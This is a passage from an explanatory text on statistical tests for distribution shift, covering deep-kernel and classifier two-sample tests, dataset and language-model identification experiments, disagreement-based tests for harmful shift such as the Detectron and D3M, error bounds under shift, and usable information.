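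The classifier's accuracy is ½*a* + ½(1 − *b*) = ½ + ½(*a* − *b*), so the MMD is the distance between that accuracy and chance. Choosing a kernel is therefore the same kind of decision as choosing a classifier.

Liu and colleagues built "deep kernels", in which a neural network converts each item to a list of features and a simple kernel then compares the lists. In one experiment, they compared real handwritten digits with fakes from a generative network. With 400 of each, the deep kernel had a power of 0.996, against 0.363 for a Gaussian kernel with a carefully tuned length-scale. In another, they compared particle collisions with and without Higgs bosons, using four measurements from each collision. The deep kernel had almost no advantage on these data, with a power of 0.403 at 3,000 samples, against 0.376 for the Gaussian. A flexible kernel is more likely to help when the data have a complicated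 structure, as images do.

They also reopened a real question. In 2019, another group had collected a new test set for CIFAR-10, called CIFAR-10.1, and tried to make it equivalent to the original. Image classifiers were nevertheless less accurate on it. A shift in the images was the main explanation on offer, but that group's own classifier test did not reject the hypothesis that the distributions were the same. Liu and colleagues trained six tests on 1,000 images from each set and applied them to 1,031 more from each, over repeated draws. The rejection rates were:

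- 0.17 and 0.59 for two tests that use simple kernels at optimised frequencies or locations
- 0.32 for the tuned Gaussian kernel
- 0.45 for a classifier's accuracy
- 0.53 for a classifier's average scores
- 0.74 for the deep kernel

All of these are well above 0.05, so the images almost certainly differ. The earlier negative result was a false negative, which is not very surprising because a test based on accuracy missed the shift in more than half of the runs here.

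How a network is trained can matter as much as its architecture. Liu and colleagues trained a deep kernel in three ways and compared the test's average power over four benchmark problems. The power was 0.60 when they trained the kernel's features as part of a classifier, 0.65 when they trained the kernel to maximise the MMD, and 0.76 when they trained it to maximise an estimate of the test's power.

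Liu and colleagues concluded that practitioners should use deep kernels instead of classifiers. Koch and colleagues, who had left classifiers out of an earlier study because of those results, later found that classifiers were consistently better on the retinal images. They suspect this is because researchers know which settings work for training an ordinary classifier, while deep kernels may need more exploration. They also trained their kernels to maximise the MMD. This objective had done worse in Liu and colleagues' experiments, but Koch and colleagues had seen no benefit from the alternative. The ranking of the two methods may therefore depend as much on tuning as on the methods.

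### When more flexibility did not help

The main contrary evidence comes from Lopez-Paz and Oquab, who gained nothing significant from more flexible detectors. They added hidden units to their 20-unit network and used fewer neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each item according to the most similar training items.

In several of those experiments, the small network left almost no room for improvement. At the 1% significance level, its power was 1.00 in all five comparisons between conference papers on different subjects, with 138 to 394 held-out papers in each. Its power was 0.997 in separating positive from negative facial expressions. Other experiments used data with only one or two dimensions, where 20 units can already produce a fairly complicated boundary. The finding is therefore good evidence that extra capacity doesn't help once a detector is adequate, but it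 does little to show that a small network would be enough for mammograms.

The type of detector still mattered in some of these experiments. One task was to detect a noisy, wave-shaped relationship between two variables. The network needed the fewest samples, but the nearest-neighbour classifier performed best when the wave oscillated quickly.

### Name That Dataset

The best-known experiment of this kind began in 2011 as a criticism of computer vision. Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros trained a classifier to guess which of 12 popular image datasets an image came from. They used a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time, on hand-designed descriptions of each image, such as the directions of its edges. If every dataset were a fair sample of the visual world, the classifier would do no better than chance. It did much better, and Torralba and Efros concluded that each dataset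 had a recognisable bias. Over the next decade, researchers built much larger and more varied datasets, partly in response.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the game with three of these: YFCC, which contains photographs from Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. They trained each network on a million images from each dataset and tested it on 10,000 others from each. Chance accuracy is 33.3%.

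| Detector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | 77.8% |
| VGG-16 | 83.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 83.8% |
| ViT-S, a transformer | 82.4% |
| ConvNeXt-T (2022) | 84.7% |
| ConvNeXt with 7,000 parameters | 72.4% |
| People (average of 20) | 45.4% |

(ConvNeXt-T has 27 million parameters.)

The result also held for other combinations of datasets. Liu and He tried all 20 ways of choosing three datasets from a list of six, and accuracy was above 62% for all of them and above 80% for 16.

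Changing the architecture barely affected the conclusion here. Every network in the table was accurate enough to justify rejecting the hypothesis that the datasets have the same distribution. So were most of the people, who were machine-learning researchers with unlimited access to labelled examples. Each person classified 100 images, and random guessing would get 45 or more right only about 1% of the time.

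Training settings had a larger effect than architecture. Liu and He normally used data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, for example by cropping them or mixing two together. With only 10,000 training images per dataset, ConvNeXt-T scored 72.4% with augmentation and 43.2% without it, which is slightly below the average person's score. With a million training images per dataset and no augmentation, it scored 76.8%, less than AlexNet scored with augmentation.

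The networks' accuracy on new images is already evidence that they did not simply memorise which dataset each training image belonged to. Liu and He also ran a control in which they drew three "pseudo-datasets" at random from YFCC, so that there was no real difference to find. With up to 10,000 images in each and no augmentation, a network learned the training labels perfectly but scored only about 33% on new images. With 100,000 images in each, training failed. On the real datasets, by contrast, more training images and stronger augmentation generally made the network more accurate on new images.

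The two studies can't establish that the networks improved faster than the datasets became more varied, because the datasets changed along with the models. A clean comparison would run the 2011 classifier on the new images and the new networks on the old ones. AlexNet's score does suggest that most of the ability was available by 2012, at least with three million training images.

### Which language model wrote this?

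Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on text in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*. They gave the same prompts to five chat models from 2024, including versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and trained detectors on 10,000 responses from each to identify which model wrote a response. Chance accuracy is 20%. A linear classifier that used only the frequencies of words and word pairs was right 85.5% of the time. Pretrained language networks further trained for the task scored between 90.5% and 97.1%.

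The choice of detector mattered more when the differences were subtler. Sun and colleagues also tested four "base" models, which are language models without the additional training that turns them into assistants. The same pretrained networks scored between 66.0% and 87.3% on these models.

Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, compared a weak detector with a strong one on several kinds of difference between language models. The weak one was logistic regression on the frequencies of words and word fragments, and the strong one was a pretrained transformer, which can also use word order and context. They trained both detectors on up to a million texts per model. They also trained the language models on identical data, except for the six public families in the first row.

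| What differs between the models | Chance | Word frequencies | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family (six families) | 16.7% | 49.2% | 85.0% |
| Size | 33.3% | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 33.3% | 39.4% | 49.4% |
| Weight decay, a form of regularisation | 33.3% | 37.9% | 43.0% |
| Random seed | 33.3% | 44.5% | 46.1% |

The transformer's advantage is 36 points for model families but less than two for random seeds, where most of the detectable difference seems to lie in word frequencies. Measured by word frequencies, changing the seed alters a model's output more than changing the learning rate does, but the transformer gives the opposite order, by only about three points. The choice of detector can therefore affect how shifts rank by size, as well as whether they are detected.

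A strong detector can miss a real difference between distributions. Sun and colleagues generated responses from one model with different sampling methods, which are rules for picking the next word. "Top-*k*" sampling picks only from the *k* most probable words, while ordinary sampling can pick any word, so the two distributions must differ. Yet the network that had scored 97.1% on chat models scored 50.0% on this task, exactly chance. A detector with access to the original model's probabilities could check for words outside the top *k*, any of which would prove that the text did not come from top-*k* sampling.

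### Content, or traces of processing?

In the dataset game, a network with 7,000 parameters beat people by 27 points. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) argue that this is suspicious, because such a small network should not do so well if the task required understanding what the images show. They propose that networks mostly rely on image resolution. The datasets contain images of different original sizes, and when researchers resize them to the same dimensions before training, this leaves faint traces that depend on the original size.

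They trained three modern networks on the same three datasets, reached accuracies of 84% to 87%, and then ran several experiments:

- They gave the networks artificial textures with no recognisable content. Of 1,000 textures created at 100 × 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 746 to 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 created at 640 × 640, a size more typical of CC, they assigned 493 to 571 to CC.
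- They shrank every image to 112 × 112 pixels and enlarged it again before training, to blur the traces. Accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.
- They shrank each image, enlarged it to its original size and subtracted the original, so that only the errors from resizing remained. Networks trained on these "residual" images scored 88% to 89%, higher than on the images themselves.

This is convincing evidence that the networks can use traces of resizing, and that they do so when nothing else is available. It is less clear how much of the original accuracy depends on these traces. Shrinking an image also destroys real detail, and accuracy afterwards was still about twice chance. Residual images also retain some content, because resizing errors are largest at edges and in fine textures, which leaves the outlines of objects visible.

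Liu and He had also considered low-level traces. Their network still scored 75% or more when they added noise, blurred the images or distorted the colours, and 78.4% when they reduced the images to 64 × 64 pixels. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that such corruptions remove other traces, such as those of file compression, but leave the effects of the original resolution largely intact.

Their own measure of differences in content avoids training on dataset labels. They passed the images through DINOv2, a network that had learned general visual features without labels, and used an algorithm to sort the resulting features into three clusters. The best match between clusters and datasets gave an accuracy of 47%. A linear classifier trained on the same features scored 67%, and further training of DINOv2 itself raised this to 86%. They conclude that the datasets differ much less in content than earlier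 work suggested.

That conclusion rests on a near-negative result from a weak detector. A clustering algorithm finds the largest groupings in the data. If images vary mainly by subject, while the datasets differ mainly in composition or style, the images will be clustered by subject and the algorithm will miss the difference between the datasets. Saleknia and Sabokrou checked for some problems of this kind. Using larger versions of DINOv2 or increasing the number of clusters to ten gave no improvement, and the method recovered known categories well on standard benchmarks, with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But categories such as frogs and trucks are far easier to separate than two broad collections of web images with overlapping subjects.

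Some of the 20-point gap between clustering and the linear classifier probably comes from traces. In another experiment, software increased the resolution of DataComp images without changing what they showed. The linear classifier could tell the enhanced versions from the originals 77% of the time, while clustering did no better than chance. Nobody has yet shown how much of the 20-point gap comes from traces and how much from content.

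The image datasets do differ somewhat in content. Among the images that clustering assigned correctly, those from CC mostly showed people, clothing and indoor scenes, those from DataComp looked like product photographs, and those from YFCC showed landscapes, streets and vehicles. Sun and colleagues found something similar in text. Their detector was still right 91.8% of the time after another model translated the chat models' responses into Chinese, and 58.1% of the time after that model summarised them, which should remove most habits of wording.

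A strong detector uses whatever separates the two samples most easily, and some cues are harder to remove than a model number printed in the corner of a scan. If the hospital's new machine saved images at a different resolution, the engineers could resample all the images, but Saleknia and Sabokrou warn that the network may then use another cue, such as the images' proportions. The engineers cannot dismiss such cues as irrelevant, because they may also change the diagnostic classifier's scores.

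### Real differences that do no harm

Even a real difference may not matter to the person running the test. In Suzuki and colleagues' experiments, models that differed only in their training settings or random seed scored nearly the same on standard benchmarks. A shift test that compared their outputs would be right to reject the hypothesis that the distributions were the same, but a company choosing between the models would have little reason to care about the difference.

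Rabanser and colleagues found a shift in MNIST, whose training and test images were supposed to have the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right than those in the test set. A direct comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the shift did not noticeably hurt a digit classifier. In another dataset, of objects on a turntable, they used views from one half of the rotation as old data and the other half as new. Their tests easily detected the shift, but the object classifier worked just as well on the new views.

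In the retinal study, an alarm could have coincided with higher accuracy. The full-resolution detector flagged the shift to female patients in 78% of tests with batches of 100, but the disease-grading network correctly graded 87.9% of images from women, compared with 86.8% of images overall.

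## Whether a shift is harmful depends on the model class

A shift changes which inputs a model receives, so whether it does harm depends on which inputs the model gets wrong. The shift to female patients, for example, was real but did not harm the performance of the network that graded eye disease.

### How one shift can harm, spare or help

Let *e(x)* be the probability that a model is wrong about input *x*. Under covariate shift, *e(x)* stays the same and only the mix of inputs changes, so the model's error rate changes by

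Σ (*q(x)* − *p(x)*) *e(x)*,

where the sum runs over all inputs. If the model is equally reliable everywhere, this is zero however large the shift.

The same shift can raise one classifier's error rate, leave another's unchanged and lower a third's. Suppose 40% of the women in a screening programme have dense breast tissue, and a new invitation policy raises this to 60%. A classifier that is wrong on 10% of dense scans and 4% of the others goes from an error rate of 6.4% to 7.6%. A second, wrong on 6% of both kinds, stays at 6%. A third, wrong on 4% of dense scans and 10% of the others, improves from 7.6% to 6.4%.

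Real models also differ in this way. In *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) used a well-known set of heart-disease records. They trained models to predict disease from nine features, such as age, cholesterol and type of chest pain, in patients from Cleveland and Hungary, then tested them on patients from Switzerland and a veterans' hospital in Long Beach, California. The AUC of boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, fell from 0.88 to 0.70. The AUC of a small neural network fell from 0.85 to 0.42, so it ranked healthy patients above sick ones more often than not.

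The two models performed almost equally well on the old data. An engineer who accepts a loss of up to 0.2 would call the shift tolerable for the trees but not for the network. The hospitals also collected their data differently, so the relation between features and disease may have changed along with the mix of patients, but both models faced the same change.

### Defining harm without labels

Measuring *e(x)* on new data requires labels, so Ginsberg and colleagues define harmful covariate shift through disagreement between models. Their definition requires a loss, a tolerance ε and a model class F. The shift from P to Q is harmful if the models in F whose loss on P is at most ε disagree with one another more on Q than on P.

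When two classifiers give different answers for the same scan, at least one is wrong. If they disagree on 30% of the new scans, their error rates on those scans add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is wrong on 15% or more. Both did well on the old scans, so those results give little reason to trust one over the other.

Nguyen and colleagues give a version for a particular deployed model *f*. The degree of harm is

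ξ = max [Q(*h* ≠ *f*) − P(*h* ≠ *f*)],

where Q(*h* ≠ *f*) is the probability that *h* and *f* disagree on a new item, and the maximum is over all models *h* in F that are accurate enough on P. The shift is harmful if ξ is above zero. They then prove that

ξ = TV − 2η.

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. The other term, η, is the amount by which the best eligible model's error exceeds that of the best possible function when the task is to agree with *f* on P and disagree with it on Q. A richer model class makes η smaller, so almost every shift counts as harmful when the class is very rich, while many do not when it is simple.

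This is closely related to the classifier-based distance between P and Q. Guessing "new" whenever *h* and *f* disagree turns *h* into a shift detector. If the disagreement is 20 percentage points higher on Q, this detector is right 60% of the time. So a failure test of this kind is a shift test with a restricted set of detectors, and this restriction is why it does not flag some harmless shifts.

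Disagreement is still only a proxy for error. If the true labelling rule has not changed and belongs to F, then any real rise in *f*'s error is also a rise in its disagreement with a member of F, so the definition covers it. It is harder to show that a rise in disagreement means a rise in error. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it does if disagreement rises by at least 2(κ + ε), where κ is an upper bound on the total variation distance and ε is the deployed model's error on old data. No real shift can meet this condition, because disagreement is an event and no event's probability can change by more than κ. A positive result therefore means only that the model may be failing, since an alternative that disagrees with it may itself be wrong.

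### How the Detectron works

Ginsberg and colleagues turned their definition into a test called the Detectron. It needs the deployed classifier, its labelled training data and a batch of new unlabelled items.

1. Train a second classifier to give the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed classifier on the new batch. Ginsberg and colleagues call this a constrained disagreement classifier.
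2. Train several of these, and record the proportion of the new batch on which they disagree with the deployed classifier.
3. Repeat the whole procedure many times with held-out batches of old data, each the same size as the new batch.
4. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on the new batch is higher than on 95% of the old batches.

The constraint in step 1 comes from the weights in the training loss. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, report that the disagreement term has a weight of about 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of training items, so the entire new batch counts for about as much as one training item. A classifier can therefore disagree on the new batch only if doing so barely increases its loss on the old data. If it succeeds, the old data did not determine the answers for the new items.

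Step 3 is necessary because a flexible classifier can learn to disagree on a few items from any source. The calibration runs measure how much disagreement this produces when nothing has changed. If the new batch comes from P, it is like the calibration batches, so the false alarm rate is about 5% whatever model class the analyst uses. Calibration doesn't prevent alarms about shifts that are real but harmless.

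A second version of the Detectron replaces the count of disagreements with entropy, which measures how evenly the classifiers spread their probability over the labels. Entropy can rise before any predicted label changes.

Ginsberg and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10.1, the replacement test set on which image classifiers are less accurate than on the original. With 50 new images, the entropy version had a power of 0.92, compared with 0.04 for the classifier two-sample test and 0.05 for the deep-kernel test. The last two figures are no higher than the tests' false-alarm rate. With about 2,000 images from each set, the same kinds of test had found this shift in 45% and 74% of runs, respectively.

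Much of the difference comes from how the tests use a small sample. If engineers run a classifier two-sample test on 50 new images and 50 old ones, using half of each for training and half for testing, the detector has only 25 examples of the new data to learn from. It must then classify at least 32 of the 50 held-out images (64%) correctly to reach significance at the 5% level, which is hard when the difference is subtle. The Detectron can use all 50 new images for both training and measurement because its calibration runs have the same opportunity to overfit. It also uses classifiers that have already learned what matters for the task from the 50,000 labelled images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

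The Detectron's results can also depend on how long it is trained. Ginsberg and colleagues found that its statistic peaked after about 50 batches and then declined. Calibrating with the same number of batches controls the false alarm rate, but an analyst who trained for much longer to get a better classifier could lose power.

The formula for the training loss matters as well. Suppose there are five possible labels and the deployed classifier has chosen the first. The Detectron's loss is the average of −log(probability) over the other four labels. Consider two possible answers from a new classifier:

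- It gives the first label a probability of 0.24 and each of the others 0.19. It still agrees with the deployed classifier, and its loss is 1.66.
- It gives the second label 0.9 and each of the others 0.025. It clearly disagrees, but its loss is 2.79.

Training therefore favours the first answer, although it was meant to produce disagreement. Marchant and colleagues prove that with more than two labels, minimising this loss can fail to maximise disagreement even with unlimited data and an unrestricted model class. They propose instead the loss −log(1 − probability of the deployed classifier's label), which is 0.27 for the first answer and 0.03 for the second.

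They then ran the Detectron with both losses on the heart-disease data, using five grades of severity as labels and boosted trees as the new classifiers. They measured the test's AUC, the probability that it gives a shifted batch a higher score than an unshifted one. The new loss raised the AUC from 0.821 to 0.908 with batches of 10 patients, and from 0.913 to 0.984 with batches of 20. With 50 patients, the test was nearly perfect under both losses. The data and the type of model were the same, so an analyst with a small batch could have missed the shift because of the loss alone.

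### A quadratic boundary

Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate the role of the model class with an artificial problem in which the true boundary between two categories is a quadratic curve. They consider two shifts, one that moves the data a short way from the training region and one that moves them much further. If the model class F contains only linear models, neither shift counts as harmful. With quadratic models, only the larger shift does, and with cubic or higher-degree models, both do.

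A simplified calculation explains the pattern. Suppose the old data lie between −1 and 1 on the horizontal axis and determine the boundary's height to within 0.01 there. Any boundary within 0.01 of the fitted one over this range is then acceptable, but the two can be further apart outside it. For polynomials of degree *d*, the largest possible gap is 0.01 × *T_d(x)*, where *T_d* is the Chebyshev polynomial of that degree (*x*, 2*x*² − 1 and 4*x*³ − 3*x* for degrees 1, 2 and 3).

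| Boundaries allowed | Largest drift at *x* = 1.5 | Largest drift at *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 0.015 | 0.03 |
| Quadratics | 0.035 | 0.17 |
| Cubics | 0.09 | 0.99 |

If a drift of 0.05 is enough to produce noticeable disagreement, straight lines trigger no alarm at either distance, quadratics trigger one only at the far distance, and cubics trigger one at both.

The result from the quadratic models is the reasonable one here because the true function is quadratic. Under the cubic models, the near shift appears harmful, even though a well-fitted quadratic classifier would still work there. But in practice nobody would know that the true function was quadratic, and the old data alone cannot rule out a cubic.

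The result from the linear models is more dangerous. Suppose the true boundary has height *x*². The flat line at 0.5 is never more than 0.5 away from it between −1 and 1, but at *x* = 3 it is 8.5 away. Every straight line that fits the old data about equally well makes nearly the same error, so the lines agree and a test based on disagreement does not detect it.

Ginsberg and colleagues' definition partly avoids this problem because it covers only models that do well on P, and a straight line does not do well on data with a curved boundary. Engineers can see this on the old data before deployment and should then choose a richer class. But the definition would not help if the boundary were straight throughout the old data and curved only beyond them, because a straight line would then pass every check on the old data.

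Nguyen and colleagues describe the choice of model class as a trade-off. Expressive models can capture complicated patterns, but they leave more room for disagreement on unfamiliar inputs, so most shifts look like deterioration. Simple models allow firm conclusions about those inputs, but the conclusions depend on the assumption that the truth is simple.

### D3M and the settings it must hold fixed

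The Detectron trains new classifiers for every batch it checks, and it needs the original training data each time. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records on the monitoring machine. D3M avoids both requirements by learning a probability distribution over the deployed model's last layer in advance and sampling alternative classifiers from it.

In their experiments, Nguyen and colleagues used the highest disagreement rate among 5,000 alternatives as the test statistic. They set the alarm threshold at a significance level of 10%, using 1,000 batches of held-out old data.

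The comparison between old and new batches is fair only if calibration and monitoring use the same temperature, batch size and number of draws. Suppose each alternative has an independent 10% chance of disagreeing with the deployed model on any item. In a batch of 50 items, the most divergent of 100 alternatives typically disagrees on 11 items, or 22%, and the most divergent of 5,000 typically disagrees on 14, or 28%. Calibrating with 100 draws and monitoring with 5,000 would therefore cause alarms on unshifted data, and the reverse would hide real shifts. Batch size has a similar effect, because extreme rates are more common in small batches. With 200 items, the most divergent of the 5,000 would usually disagree on less than 20%.

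Nguyen and colleagues compared D3M with other tests on three shifts known to reduce accuracy. They used the heart-disease data, CIFAR-10.1 and Camelyon17, which contains images of lymph-node tissue from several hospitals. The table gives the power of four of the tests with 50 new items.

| Test | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Detectron | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
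| Classifier two-sample test | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.59 |
| Deep-kernel test | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.69 |

(The Detectron's figure for CIFAR-10.1 apparently refers to the version that counts disagreements.)

The classifier two-sample test was the best of the four on data with nine medical features but useless on small photographs, so a hospital can't choose a test based on one benchmark. D3M was competitive, but its results varied widely between runs. On the heart data, its power had a standard deviation of 0.33 over ten random seeds. Larger batches largely solved this problem. With 200 items per batch, D3M's average power was 0.99 on both the heart data and CIFAR-10.1.

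These figures probably overstate D3M's performance. Its significance level was 10%, whereas Ginsberg and colleagues used 5% for the Detectron. Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly by how well they detected the harmful shifts, which a hospital can't do because it has no examples of future shifts. They counted only runs in which the false alarm rate on separate old data was below 10%. A hospital can and should make the same check, because too high a temperature can make D3M raise an alarm on any batch, shifted or not.

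The evidence on harmless shifts comes from the records of more than 200,000 hospital patients. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on admissions before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then monitored it on later half-years. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M raised few false alarms, fewer than the other methods. They also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with more and more patients over 85. Performance fell clearly, and D3M detected this about as well as the strongest of the other tests.

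Another kind of failure does not go away with more data. Suppose one acceptable alternative disagrees with the deployed model on 2% of old items and 8% of new ones, and another disagrees on 10% of old items and 5% of new ones. The first alternative makes the shift harmful by definition. But the test compares the highest disagreement on old data, 10%, with the highest on new data, 8%, so it raises no alarm. Nguyen and colleagues prove that in such cases the test's power stays on the order of the significance level, however large the samples. They propose using a more accurate deployed model, since a stricter standard on the old data would exclude alternatives like the second one.

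### Putting a number on the damage

An alarm does not tell engineers how bad the new error rate might be. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, derive an upper limit from unlabelled data. Their starting point is an identity. If *y\** is the true labelling rule, then

error of *f* on Q = error of *f* on P + [Q(*f* ≠ *y\**) − P(*f* ≠ *y\**)].

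The term in brackets is unknown, because *y\** is unknown on the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg replace *y\** with a "critic", a classifier trained to agree with *f* on old data and disagree with it on new data. They assume that the critic's value for the bracket is at least as large as the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error on Q is then no more than

error on the old sample + the critic's value on the samples + √((*n*_P + 4*n*_Q) log(1/δ) / (2*n*_P *n*_Q)),

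where *n*_P and *n*_Q are the sample sizes. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of old scans, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old scans and 12% of new ones. With 10,000 scans of each kind and δ = 0.01, the last term is 3.4 percentage points, so the limit is 5 + 10 + 3.4 = 18.4%.

The assumption is plausible because the critic is trained to make this particular classifier look wrong, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. But it requires a critic from a rich enough class. Rosenfeld and Garg's critics are linear functions of either the deployed network's internal features or its outputs. Over 11 image benchmarks, excluding one family of training methods, the limit from the full features was never too low, but it exceeded the true error by 28 percentage points on average. Critics that used only the outputs reduced this gap to 15 points, and the limit still held in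 98.9% of cases. When Rosenfeld and Garg restricted the critics further, to a few principal components of the features, the limits kept getting tighter and eventually became too low.

A weak critic makes a classifier look safer than it is, just as a weak detector makes two samples look alike. Rosenfeld and Garg try several starting points and hyper-parameters for the critic and keep the critic that gives the largest value on held-out data. They also found that an over-restricted critic learns much more slowly to agree with the deployed classifier on old data, which is a partial warning sign.

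The exception is domain-adversarial training, a family of methods that penalise a network for keeping features that distinguish old data from new. A hospital might use it to make its classifier ignore the difference between two scanners. The penalty also removes the information a critic needs to disagree with the classifier only on the new scans, even if the classifier is making many mistakes there. The limit held for only 75% of shifts when critics used just the outputs. It held for all of them when critics used the full features, though it was more conservative, as usual.

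Mishra and Liu (2025) address the excess caution in *ODD*. Where old and new data overlap, the critic is trained both to agree and to disagree with the deployed classifier, and it ends up disagreeing more than it should. Their method reduces the reward for disagreement on new items that resemble old ones, which gives tighter limits that remain reliable on their benchmarks. But the method relies on another classifier, trained to tell old data from new, to identify those items. If that classifier is too weak to detect the shift, it will treat unfamiliar items as partly similar to old ones, and the limit may be too low.

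Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that no method can bound the error under a shift without some assumption. Their assumption is at least explicit, so engineers can consider whether their own classifier is likely to violate it.

### Does any model matter except the deployed one?

If the hospital had labels for the new scans, its engineers could assess its single classifier without considering how other models would perform. With 500 confirmed diagnoses from a random sample of those scans, for example, they could measure an error rate of 7% to within about two percentage points.

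Without labels, the engineers can only infer the deployed classifier's condition from other models. In the quadratic example, the near shift passes the test for the same deployed boundary if the alternatives are quadratic, but raises an alarm if they are cubic. The limit on a single network's error can also be valid with one set of critics and invalid with another. When the engineers recheck a verdict on the deployed model, they should therefore vary these other models, the loss used to train them, and the length of training.

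Deployed classifiers also change. If a hospital had checked its boosted trees on the heart-disease shift and found the loss acceptable, it could not have used that result to predict the loss for the neural network it installed the following year. Comparing two models is enough to show that the size of the loss need not carry over from one to the other, but showing how widely models usually differ requires comparing accuracy under shift across many networks.

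Anyone who calls a shift harmful or harmless has to specify which models they mean. For any real covariate shift, a classifier that is always wrong on the inputs that have become more common and right on all others will get worse, and its error rate will rise by the full total variation distance. If every input has a single correct label, another possible classifier makes no mistakes, so the shift can't hurt it. Neither "harmful" nor "harmless" is therefore true for all possible models. The engineers could defend a narrower statement, for example that among boosted-tree models with an AUC of at least 0.85 on the old patients, none that they tried lost more than 0.05 on the new ones.

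## Whether a signal is present depends on who is looking

Signal tests raise the same difficulty as tests for harm, because whether an input carries information about a label depends on which models may use the input as well as on the data. In the retinal photographs described earlier, for example, a deep network detected signs of the patients' sex that human experts cannot see.

### Encrypted text and usable information

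Suppose an analyst wants to predict from restaurant reviews whether each customer was satisfied. Encrypted reviews still contain the answer, because anyone who can decrypt them can read it. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is the same for the encrypted reviews as for the originals, because it doesn't depend on how much computation it takes to decode them. But an ordinary text classifier trained on the encrypted reviews would do little better than guess.

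Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use encryption to motivate a measure that depends on a set V of permitted predictors. Each predictor *f* takes either an input or an empty input, ∅, and gives a probability for every label. There are two entropies:

H_V(*Y*) = the smallest average of −log₂ *f*[∅](*Y*) that any *f* in V achieves,

H_V(*Y* | *X*) = the smallest average of −log₂ *f*[*X*](*Y*) that any *f* in V achieves.

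The first is the uncertainty that remains for the best predictor without the input, and the second is the uncertainty that remains with it. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(*X* → *Y*) = H_V(*Y*) − H_V(*Y* | *X*).

Usable information is measured in bits. It is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that predictors in V be able to ignore the input. If V contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains only ordinary text classifiers, usable information is close to zero for the encrypted reviews, and decrypting them raises it. Computation on an input can add usable information about the label, but it cannot add Shannon information. This difference can explain why a network's learned features are often easier to classify than raw pixels.

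To estimate it, an analyst trains one model with the inputs and another with empty inputs, then compares them on held-out data. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2022), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, also give each item its own score, the pointwise V-information:

PVI(*x* → *y*) = log₂ *g′*[*x*](*y*) − log₂ *g*[∅](*y*),

where *g′* is the model trained with inputs and *g* the one trained without. The average score over all items is the usable information. A single score can be negative, which means that the input made the correct label look less likely, and sometimes the reason is that the label is wrong. SNLI is a collection of sentence pairs whose labels state whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. One of its lowest-scoring pairs, at −7.9 bits, describes a woman laughing and then states that she is not laughing. The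 label is "implies".

### Opposite verdicts on the same data

Suppose both low and high levels of some substance in the blood are signs of a disease. A quarter of patients have a low level (*x* = −1), half have a normal level (*x* = 0) and a quarter have a high level (*x* = 1). The disease affects 90% of patients with a low or high level and 10% of those with a normal level. Half of all patients are ill, so without the blood test the uncertainty about whether a patient is ill is 1 bit.

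Let the first model class be logistic regression on *x*. Its predicted risk can only rise or fall with *x*. Since low and high levels are equally dangerous, the best slope is zero, and the model predicts a 50% risk for every patient. The uncertainty is still 1 bit, so the usable information is zero.

The second class adds a term for *x*², so it can give the correct risks of 90% and 10%. The remaining uncertainty is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits, and the usable information is 0.531 bits. An analyst using this class would report that the blood test removes more than half of the uncertainty, while one using the first class would call the test worthless.

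The 0.531 bits under the second class are the average of the pointwise scores. An ill patient with a high level scores log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.5 = 0.85, and a healthy patient with the same level scores log₂ 0.1 − log₂ 0.5 = −2.32. Nine patients in ten get the first score, so the average is 0.9 × 0.85 − 0.1 × 2.32 = 0.53.

In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) found an equally sharp difference between linear and quadratic models when they hid the same pattern as in the brightness-and-contrast example in lists of 64 numbers. The linear models were right 50.1% of the time and the quadratic models 100%.

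### When a larger class finds more

The class with *x*² contains the whole linear class, because the coefficient of *x*² can be zero. Xu and colleagues prove that adding predictors to V never raises either entropy, but the difference between the two could still rise or fall. Ethayarajh and colleagues add the condition that both classes can model the label distribution, meaning that they can give the true frequency of each label when there is no input. The first entropy is then the same for both classes and only the second can fall, so the task is at least as easy for the larger class. They conclude that analysts need not try simpler models to find out how difficult a dataset is.

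The result can fail without the condition. Suppose 25% of patients are ill and a blood test identifies them perfectly. For unrestricted predictors, the test provides 0.81 bits of usable information, which removes all the uncertainty. If predictors can only give a 1%, 50% or 99% probability of illness, the best one without the test always gives 50%, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. With the test, the uncertainty falls to 0.01 bits. The smaller class therefore has 0.99 bits of usable information, more than the larger one, but only because its best guess without the test was worse.

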